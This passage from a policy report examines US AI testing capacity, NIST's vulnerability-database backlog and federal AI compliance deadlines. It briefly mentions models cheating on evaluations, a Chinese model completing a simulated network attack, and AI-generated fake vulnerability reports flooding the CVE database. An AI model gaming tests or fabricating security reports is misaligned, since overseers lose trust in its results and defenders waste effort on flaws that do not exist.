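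Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November.

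Control had also begun to shift towards the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, reports that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would date White House involvement to about April, the month Burns left. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

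The November account of officials being asked to report informally to a White House office comes from two anonymous former officials, so the exact arrangement is uncertain. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that critics worry the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

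### The halt to publication

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the claim to several unnamed people. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he noted that the centre's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

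The centre has published some research since the reported order, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST released the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, about five weeks after the reported order. The same month, the centre and the UK institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of 10 attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access. By early December, NIST had also listed an item on GLM-5.3, a set of practices for handling incidents, and a draft guide, open for comment until February 22, 2027, to measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

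Publication has only partly resumed. None of the model assessments listed since June is of an American model. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because the centre's best-known public evaluations before June were also of Chinese models. American models appear in them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, rates that model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But readers learn about an American model only after a Chinese one has caught up with it, which is late for anyone worried about the most capable systems.

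Even the reports on Chinese models may contain less than before. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was to study whether those models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the party, wrote to Lutnick in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing such findings.

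### Ten million dollars or fifteen

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says the UK has almost six times as much. The difference is a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. The centre receives the loan over two years, or $5 million a year.

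The two comparisons agree once the loan is taken into account. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so a UK budget of about $85 million would fit both "about one-eighth" and "almost six times". The $10 million figure is the better guide to the centre's long-term funding, because permanent posts can't be planned around a loan that ends after two years. The $15 million figure is closer to what the centre can spend in 2026.

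The UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US institute, according to Transformer. It also has almost six times the money, or somewhat less than twice as much per employee. The extra money could go towards higher salaries, computing power or outside contractors.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from the two comparisons |
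| Staff | Less than a third of the UK's | More than three times the US centre's |
| Leadership in November 2026 | An acting director who also runs NIST | Two directors |
| Access to developers' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |
| Model findings published since June 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | American and Chinese models |

The UK institute hasn't been perfectly stable either. In September 2025 it got an interim director, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November 2026 it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

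Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. That fits the difference in staff and money, but the centre may also have reported problems that the developers fixed without naming it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about tests.

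### Why the government struggles to hire testers

The centre's staff seem to be well qualified. Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But the centre has to compete for a small number of people with companies that pay far more, and it has to follow federal hiring rules.

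Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016. Just over 1,600 of them, a little under 3 percent, explicitly mentioned AI skills. The yearly number rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when the Biden administration was campaigning to recruit AI specialists. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. These counts are an imperfect measure of AI hiring because not every listing leads to a hire, and some recent listings for AI work don't mention AI. Brookings thinks this omission could put off qualified candidates.

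Both pay and the hiring process make it hard for agencies to recruit. Hiring is slow, especially for jobs that need a security clearance, and applicants do better if they already know how federal hiring works. Those who are hired often have little room for promotion. To speed up hiring, agencies used a faster route for about a third of AI listings, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings. The newer US Tech Force recruits people from industry and elsewhere for two years. That brings in skills quickly, but an evaluator who leaves after two years takes away much of what they learned about how models cheat and where the test equipment fails.

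Job security used to make up for some of the lower pay. But managers can dismiss new federal employees more easily during their probation, which lasts up to three years depending on the agency. When the Trump administration cut the workforce in early 2025, many of the AI specialists from the recruitment campaign had been in their jobs for less than a year, so the cuts may have hit these new hires hardest. Brookings says it is unclear how many of the specialists the government lost.

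### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the US government a large new testing job. Its main part sets a 60-day deadline for developing the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access to models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, are responsible for both. The offices they must consult include the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. The order doesn't mention the testing centre.

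The order also provides very little money for the work. It tells agencies to act "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the only cost it assigns to a department is the cost of publishing the order. The order separately creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which was due within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding to run it.

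The White House gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the Tech Force's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists. The benchmark had the same deadline, so anyone hired through the new routes would arrive after it was due. According to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law and policy institute, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The center also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead such work. The NSA has plenty of computer security experts and has largely avoided deep cuts, though its leadership was purged in 2025, so its shortage is probably less severe than those at CISA and the Treasury.

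The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to test a covered model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the order President Trump signed allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft had also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations.

Thirty days may be enough for a first look. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release and covered safeguards as well as capabilities, though the centre could download that model without negotiating anything. A month leaves little time to settle a disagreement with a developer or fix what the testers find, and the order doesn't specify what happens if the agencies haven't finished by then. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could presumably release the model anyway.

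The agencies roughly met their deadline of Saturday, August 1. That Monday, a White House official announced that the details of the tests were final but didn't explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). After the group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

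A supervisor who checked only whether a framework existed by August could mark the requirement as met, but that check wouldn't show whether the agencies can carry out the tests it describes. Outsiders can't judge that because they can't read the framework. The order had left the testing centre out, but by October it was back in the process with a role in the framework, according to Reuters.

### Would more money have changed anything?

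Transformer argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence, and that more funding alone might not let it do its job. One way to test this is to ask whether a bigger budget would have prevented what went wrong in 2026.

More money clearly wouldn't have changed several of the most serious events. In June a bureau of the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, on whom the evaluations seem to have had little influence. The Brennan Center points out that the department acted before the new classified testing process could have started. The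 centre had tested the model in time, and its parent department had the legal power to act, but nobody was required to consider the test results when using that power. More money also wouldn't have kept Burns in the job or stopped the order to halt publication.

Finding more of the vulnerabilities missing from the developers' documents, by contrast, takes people and computing power. Here the UK comparison supports the capacity explanation. The British institute has no legal power over developers and, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), isn't trying to impose requirements on them, so legal authority can't explain why it has more findings than the US institute.

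The UK institute also has better connections in its own government, so its success is hard to attribute to money alone. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Closeness to the head of government hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings, which is some reason to worry less about White House supervision. But most of those findings concern American companies, so a British prime minister has less reason to mind them than an American president would.

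The two explanations, money and politics, also overlap. A centre that loses two directors in four months and can't publish its work on the leading models will find it harder to recruit researchers, who usually care about both, even if Congress funds more posts. And the officials who sidelined the centre belong to the administration that proposes its budget. Two institutes are too few to show how much of the gap is due to money and how much to politics.

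The centre's work wasn't checkbox compliance, because its staff examined models and found real weaknesses in them. But the centre had no power to act on those weaknesses, so a larger staff would mostly have given the White House more findings that it was free to ignore.

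## When incoming work outgrows the reviewers: NIST's vulnerability database

NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a free public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Its analysts don't test AI models, but the database is a useful comparison because its work arrives as thousands of similar records. Anyone can count how many come in and how many NIST finishes, and auditors have measured both.

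Most of the evidence comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), which covers October 2023 to December 2025. The inspector general mainly blames poor management for the backlog, while NIST and several practitioners point to lost funding and rising volume. The published numbers allow a rough check of both explanations.

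### How analysts enrich a record

Researchers and vendors report flaws to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each one a number and a short description. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, sponsors the programme. The NVD imports each new record within about an hour, and analysts then "enrich" it by scoring the flaw's severity, categorising its cause, collecting references, and listing the affected products and versions in a standard machine-readable format. A hospital's security software can compare that list with the programs the hospital has installed and warn its staff of a match.

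The severity score and the product list take up about 80 percent of the time, most of it on the product list. If a product isn't yet in NIST's dictionary of names, an analyst has to add it by hand.

The analysts are contractors, and nearly all of them work for one firm. Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) counts 21 analysts. According to NIST (2026), they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. If 21 people did all of that work, each finished about 2,000 records, or about eight every working day.

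### The promise to finish by September 2024

The backlog began with a gap between contracts. In January 2021 a larger company bought NIST's contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. By July 2022 NIST's managers knew they would need a new contract before February 2024, but they didn't have one in place until May 2024. Enrichment almost stopped between February and May, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

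In May 2024 NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, so the analysts had to finish about 3,250 old records a month plus all the new ones. The inspector general put the total at about 6,200 a month, which implies about 2,950 new records. Monthly counts in *CVE trends* (2026), by the security vendor SOCRadar, imply nearly the same number of new records.

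NIST had no internal plan for reaching 6,200. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing but enrichment could have finished only about 5,300 a month, so NIST could not have kept its promise.

| | Records a month |
|---|---|
| New records, June to September 2024 | About 2,900 |
| Needed to clear the backlog by the end of September | About 6,200 |
| Possible with every analyst trained and assigned | About 5,300 |
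| Most that NIST finished in any month through 2025 | No more than 5,000 |
| New records, 2025 average | About 4,000 |
| Records NIST finished, 2025 average | About 3,500 |
| New records, August 2026 | 10,536 |

Based on the same figures, the backlog seems to have been avoidable for a while. A team finishing 5,300 records a month while 2,950 arrived would have cleared the backlog of 13,000 in about five and a half months, roughly six weeks after the September date. It could then have kept up for nearly all of 2025. Instead, the backlog grew to over 27,000 by the end of that year.

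Training explains part of the shortfall in 2024 but not in 2025, when the team was complete. Managers were still giving analysts other tasks, such as answering emails from the public and supporting another NIST programme. The estimate of 5,300 may also be too high, since NIST had never reached it.

By 2026, reassigning analysts would no longer have been enough. The inspector general had projected just over 60,000 new flaws for the year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on November 13, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. If each analyst processed eight records a day, NIST would have needed about 63 analysts to keep up with the records that arrived in August.

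VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the recent growth to people using AI to search for flaws. NIST's lawyers had similarly argued, about the original backlog, that the contract lapsed just as AI was spreading and the number of discovered flaws was rising fast. This explanation fits 2026 well but not the summer of 2024, because new records were then arriving at little more than half the rate a full team could have handled.

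### Late records and inconsistent scores

Delays matter more for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. CISA keeps a catalogue of these flaws, and federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix each one. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that NIST had not yet analysed when they entered the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich the records of about 77 of them (34 percent).

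The inspector general chose the one-weekday limit. NIST had told its analysts which flaws to handle first but not how quickly. The 34 percent also counts a record two days late the same as one two months late, so it can't show how much harm the delays did. In April 2026 NIST wrote that it had always prioritised these flaws, which could well be true, since records handled first can still be late if the work is slow. NIST now aims to enrich these flaws within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026).

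The inspector general also tested whether two people would score a flaw's severity the same way. Under the version of the scoring standard used in the test, a score depends on eight choices, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much private data the attacker could then read. The inspector general drew 72 flaws at random and divided them among three of the office's own cybersecurity specialists so that two people scored each flaw. They could analyse 69, and the two scorers made the same eight choices for only 8, or 12 percent.

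Matching on all eight choices is a strict test. Two people who agree on each choice 76 percent of the time would match on all eight only about 11 percent of the time if their disagreements were unrelated. But even small disagreements can change which flaws a security team fixes first. For one flaw in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026), NIST and the submitter agreed on five of the eight choices. On the other three, the submitter rated the possible damage low and NIST rated it high. Under the standard's formula, that difference raises the score from 6.3 to 8.8 out of 10, or from "medium" to "high".

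The 12 percent figure does not directly measure NIST's accuracy, because NIST's analysts took no part in the test. CyberScoop's *Federal audit reveals NIST's NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication* misreports it as how often NIST's scores matched those of independent evaluators. NIST responded that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score.

The inspector general concluded that NIST shouldn't spend time rescoring flaws that others have scored. But if scores depend so much on the scorer, that is also a reason to have one trained team score everything, so that users can compare flaws from different vendors. NIST made this argument and added that vendors' scores may be biased, though it gave the inspector general no evidence. Having NIST's analysts score the same 72 flaws would have shown whether their training makes them more consistent.

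### Waiting for every field

In NIST's system, analysts had to complete every field before they could publish an enriched record. Suppose an analyst settles a flaw's severity in ten minutes but needs another hour to work out which versions of an obscure product it affects. The severity score alone would help a security team decide whether to act that day, but the team would not get it until the product list was finished.

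The rule did more harm from May 2024, when CISA began publishing its own enrichment data, covering nearly the same fields. NIST could have imported that data and left its analysts to fill the gaps. But its system couldn't show where data came from, so CISA's work would have looked like NIST's, and NIST refused to use it until it had changed the system and its procedures in March 2025. NIST reasonably wanted to label sources correctly, but the changes took ten months, during which NVD users went without data that another federal agency had already published.

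A rule like this does some good because it stops an overloaded team from publishing half-empty records as finished. In the general model of overload, staff save time by completing the form and skipping the examination. At the NVD, the form was hard to complete without doing the work, so a visible queue built up instead. A better rule would have kept the gaps visible and let analysts publish each field as soon as it was ready.

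### Lost money and late decisions

The inspector general describes a loss of capacity, though mostly in an appendix. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's funding, and nothing the next year. This cut, the contract gap and the months of training left NIST short of money and analysts.

The main findings concern NIST's management of the database, for which it had no strategic plan. NIST missed the September date and did not set a new one, and by the end of 2025 its last public update on the backlog was more than nine months old. The division chief in charge of the NVD cited other priorities and was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's leaders transferred funds only after enrichment had been at a near standstill for over a month.

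NIST also failed to coordinate with CISA. The two agencies used the same contractor and repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000 over some 20 months, or $120,000 a year. The inspector general thinks that cutting back on severity scoring could free another $400,000 a year. Together these savings would be worthwhile, but they come to about $520,000 a year, one-seventh of what CISA had stopped paying.

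NIST accepted all six recommendations, though its lawyers rejected the draft report as unfair and incomplete. They wrote that the division had asked for more resources and that NIST's laboratory budget had also fallen by about $20 million. NIST used one-time funds to replace 60 percent of CISA's contribution in 2024 ($2.285 million) and 53 percent in 2025 ($2 million). The inspector general's published comments on the response leave unresolved whether the division chief asked for money.

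Some practitioners sided with NIST. In CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026), Jeff Williams of Contrast Security called the backlog "a money story". Just Security argues that Congress should provide tens of millions of dollars more each year and pay for several times as many analysts.

NIST's lawyers also argued that the law requires severity scoring. The statute they cite covers only flaws in open-source software, and Braden Perry, a lawyer interviewed by CSO Online, pointed out that it doesn't require NIST to recalculate others' scores. In technical comments printed after the lawyers' memo, NIST conceded that the mandate "may not require independent, duplicative calculation" for every flaw, so at least some of the workload was NIST's choice.

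A lack of money explains the February 2024 halt least well. NIST had known for 19 months that it needed a new contractor, and even with enough funding, signing the contract late would have left it with nobody to do the work. Funding and management both contributed to the growth of the backlog in 2025, though it's hard to say how much each contributed. By the summer of 2026, 21 analysts could not have kept every record up to date, even with good management.

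### NIST stops trying to enrich everything

NIST announced a new policy on April 15, 2026, after it had seen the draft report. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and flaws in software the federal government uses or defines as critical. It still lists the others, and users can request enrichment by email. It has also stopped routinely rescoring flaws that arrive with a score.

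NIST moved all backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This could make the official backlog look much smaller without analysts reading any of them, which is a reason to be suspicious of later backlog figures. But NIST announced the change, and each record is labeled with its status. England's Environment Agency did something worse when its system gave the top compliance rating to sites that nobody had inspected.

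Prioritising makes sense if most flaws do little harm, and VulnCheck figures reported by Cornelißen suggest that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of them. But it is hard to know in advance which ones they will exploit. Just Security compares waiting for a flaw to enter CISA's catalogue to calling a lifeguard after someone has drowned. The comparison is a little unfair, because the other two categories don't depend on an attack having happened. Still, a small hospital may use software that falls outside all three categories, and it probably can't afford a commercial service to fill the gap.

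Some of the new records also describe flaws that don't exist. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one source, and all 54 reached the database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). More submissions don't always mean more real flaws, but somebody still has to sort the submissions.

NIST is now trying to automate part of the work. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool for enrichment, and a request for public advice on modernising the database, with comments due by October 13, 2026. *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September session on early results from using an AI agent workflow at the NVD. If the tools work, the figure of eight records per analyst per day will soon understate NIST's capacity. But when the inspector general tried an AI model on the severity test, it was about as inconsistent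 as the human specialists, so someone will have to check the tools' output.

### How far the comparison extends to AI testing

AI testers face the same basic problem because they don't control how much work arrives. Developers choose when to release models, just as researchers and vendors choose when to report flaws, and neither group has to wait for the government to hire. New funding also takes time to add capacity. The NVD's new analysts needed about six months to become fully trained, and their job is more routine than building a test that a model can't cheat on. Before an agency promises to test every new model by a certain date, it should calculate whether its staff can keep up with the incoming work, which NIST didn't do for its September 2024 deadline.

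The NVD's numbers don't apply to AI evaluation. An analyst finishes several NVD records a day, while a model evaluation can take a team weeks, and no two evaluations are alike. An agency can't set a target number of evaluations per tester without encouraging shallow ones. Enrichment is also closer to checking documents than to testing, because analysts work from public information and don't test the flaws themselves. An AI evaluator who worked that way would be relying on the developer's account of its own model.

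Leaving review work to the people who submit it is also riskier in AI oversight. NIST can accept a vendor's severity score and let users challenge it because outside researchers can often examine the software. Outsiders may be able to send questions to a closed AI model, but they can't inspect its weights or repeat the developer's internal tests.

The NVD's backlog was easy to see because every flaw has a number and NIST's database shows which records are unfinished, although NIST's dashboard displayed wrong figures for at least four months in 2025. No similar public list shows which AI models the government's testers meant to examine and didn't. If the US testing centre skips a model or runs only half the usual tests on it, outsiders may never find out.

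## How deadlines turn risk management into filings

A fixed deadline makes lateness even easier for an agency's superiors to see, but shallow tests remain just as hard to spot. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) add in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that any budget cut for a missed deadline follows quickly, while the damage from a bad decision may take years to appear.

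They define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it. A deadline doesn't always affect the quality of the work. In their example, a university dean allows professors no more than 30 minutes to grade a term paper. Nothing changes for a professor who used to take 15 minutes, but one who used to take an hour may give students less feedback.

The invented agency's engineers can test at most 14 of its 40 systems a year. If a new rule gave the agency a year to test all 40, its managers would have to switch off the other 26, admit that they are late, decide that some of the systems don't need testing, or accept whatever the vendor has already done. Reading the files on 26 systems takes 208 hours, while testing them would take 31,200.

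### Ninety-four requirements

Agencies have many AI duties at once. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 94 requirements, current in July 2025, that applied government-wide or had government-wide effects. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB documents. Ten executive-branch groups had a role in overseeing or advising on the work.

The total of 94 overstates the load on any one agency, because many of the duties each apply to only one body, such as the National Science Foundation. Some also have little to do with safety. GAO's summary lists nine kinds of duty for agencies in general, including keeping an inventory, writing policies and publishing an AI strategy by September 30, 2025. None of the nine explicitly mentions testing a system, although the duty to follow federal standards for AI presumably covers it.

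Agencies were already behind on older AI requirements. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four, and the other 16 had carried out none.

September 30, 2025 was also the deadline for agencies to publish plans for complying with OMB's new AI memo. That autumn, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found only about 20 plans and 14 strategies. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither, and the Department of Agriculture had a strategy but no plan.

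Some of the plans had changed little since the year before. The Department of Energy described its problems with data and computing in almost the same words as in 2024, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) repeated much of its earlier text. The repeated text may still be accurate, because a shortage of good data or skilled staff can last more than a year, but a reader can't tell whether anyone looked at the problem again before copying it.

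### What agencies had to do by April 3, 2026

The most important deadline for safety came six months later. On April 3, 2025, OMB had given agencies 365 days to "document implementation" of seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test each system, assess its impact, monitor it in use, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public send feedback.

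If an agency can't do all this, its chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for AI policy, can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary where the law allows. A small, short pilot is exempt if the officer certifies it, and a use that doesn't meet the definition of high-impact needs none of the seven practices. Otherwise, the agency must stop using the AI function.

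OMB also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which may make the easier exits more tempting.

The Biden administration had already set rules similar to most of these in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Trump administration kept the grounds for a waiver word for word and also kept the methods for testing a system whose code the vendor won't share, but it loosened several details.

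| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Duty attached to the date | Implement the practices by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI | Document implementation by April 3, 2026; stop any non-compliant use |
| Independent reviewer reads | The impact assessment and the test results | The impact assessment |
| Review after deployment | At least once a year, with new tests | Periodic, where feasible |
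| Discrimination | Test whether performance differs significantly between demographic groups | Describe possible effects on civil rights; monitor for violations where feasible |
| Extra time | Up to a year, if OMB agrees | No extensions |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing | Exempt, under conditions |

The change from "implement" to "document implementation" is smaller than it looks, because an agency must still stop a use that doesn't comply. The change to the independent review could matter more, because the impact assessment has to summarise the testing data but doesn't have to include the results.

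When the extension was dropped, agencies also lost a way to be open about delays. In 2024 an agency could ask OMB for more time if it explained the delay, described its interim safeguards and gave a plan for finishing. From 2025 an agency that needed three more months had to stop using the tool, find an exemption or miss the deadline.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, "a pretty decent runway". Agencies may have spent some of those two years waiting to learn which rules the new administration would keep. Even so, two years is long enough to test a few tools, so lack of time is a poor excuse for an agency with one or two high-impact uses, though a better one for an agency with 90.

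### What agencies had published in April 2026

The VA had 90 such uses in deployment. In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline, and the VA replied that it had complied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Its updated inventory had entries in all nine risk-management fields for each of the 90 uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopy and breast exam results.

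That makes 810 entries, 630 of which would be multiple choice on OMB's standard form. The VA may well have good test files behind its answers, but, as with the fraud tool, a filled-in field doesn't show whether a test was any good.

NASA's record was less complete but in some ways more informative. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as unfinished. The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses but gave no information about an appeal process for either. An outsider can at least see from these gaps what to ask about.

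The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had deployed one high-impact AI use that did not yet meet all the requirements. Under the memo, the agency should have stopped using it by then unless it had a waiver. FedScoop does not report a shutdown or a waiver. The EPA replied that it was still confirming the status of its AI uses and would take "any necessary corrective actions".

Agencies removed other uses from the high-impact category. The EPA reclassified an AI records-management system, and the Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After reclassification, the memo no longer required the agencies to test, monitor or review these systems.

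The new labels could be right, because the output of an assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents usually isn't a principal basis for serious decisions. A contractor runs Oak Ridge, and the memo's definition of an agency excludes contractor-operated government facilities, so the requirements may not have applied there. But the timing is suspicious, and reclassifying a use takes much less work than testing it. To reclassify a use in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an agency must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary. For other uses, changing one entry in the inventory may be enough.

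Waivers involve more paperwork and scrutiny, which may be why FedScoop found almost none. The one it describes waives the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had already classified that tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver.

The departments that had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update included Justice, Transportation, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Commerce, NIST's parent department. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this didn't excuse the department because "people knew this deadline was coming up."

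Reporters could identify these departments by checking websites and sending emails, but they couldn't have listed the departments with shallow tests that way. This supports the idea that lateness is easier to see than shallow testing, but it doesn't show that being seen matters much. FedScoop reports no penalty for any of the late departments. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish real deadlines from nominal ones, and April 3 looks nominal in these cases. The departments hadn't shown publicly that they had complied, but they may have had the records internally, since the memo asks agencies to document their practices by the date and be ready to report them.

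### Seventeen risk assessments in 90 days

An earlier deadline produced the opposite result. Agencies submitted every document on time, but none was complete. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and food, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. Nine agencies sent 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, one for each of 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts how many of the 17 completed each of six activities that GAO drew from federal guidance on assessing risk.

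| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The level of risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps at a waterworks. One kind of failure happens about once in ten years and costs $5 million, and another happens once in a thousand years and costs $100 million. The first costs an average of $500,000 a year and the second $100,000, so the operator should probably address the more frequent failure first. An assessment based only on harm would rank the rarer one higher.

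Only one of the 17 assessments estimated how likely the risks were, and even that one did not evaluate the level of risk. The agencies still recommended remedies, such as testing AI systems and adding a kill switch, but without knowing the level of risk they had little basis for choosing among them. One assessment referred to multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable without identifying them.

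The agencies told GAO that the 90-day deadline was a significant challenge. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses or risks in their sectors. GAO adds a third cause, the guidance and template that Homeland Security sent the agencies in late 2023, after the 90 days had begun. This cause fits the table best. The template had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the remedies, but no instruction to say how likely each risk was, how serious it was overall, or which remedy went with which risk.

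The agencies therefore did well on most of what the template asked for and badly on what it left out. With more time, some might have noticed the omissions, and one agency did estimate likelihood within the 90 days. But a longer deadline with the same template could easily have produced longer documents with the same gaps. The review can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the template, because all the agencies had the same 90 days and most followed the same template. GAO was itself checking documents, so it established that parts were missing but not whether the risks the agencies listed were the important ones.

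The agencies had 90 days to write 17 assessments. Homeland Security improved the template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that the department fix this quickly, and the department agreed, setting a target of March 31, 2025. In January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due, President Trump revoked the order that required them. Homeland Security later told GAO that a wider review of infrastructure policy had put the work on hold. In February 2026 GAO listed the recommendation as still open. The department expected to finish correcting the template by March 31, 2027, which would bring the total time to more than two years.

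### Drugs approved just before the deadline

None of these records shows whether a deadline made an examination worse. The best evidence on this comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines are safe and effective enough to sell in the United States. A drug the FDA examined too quickly may later hurt people, and researchers can count the warnings and withdrawals that follow.

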